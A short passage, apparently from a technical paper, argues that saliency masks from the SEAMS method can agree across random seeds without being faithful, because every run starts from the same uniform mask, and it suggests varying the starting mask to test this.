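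Masks can agree closely across seeds without being faithful. The centred Gaussian, for example, is identical for every seed and every network. The seeds in this experiment also changed only the random distortions, blurs and crops, because SEAMS always starts from the same uniform mask. Shitole and colleagues found several separate sufficient regions in many pictures, and a search that always starts from the same place may keep finding the same one. Starting from different masks would show how much of the agreement comes from the network and how much from the starting point.
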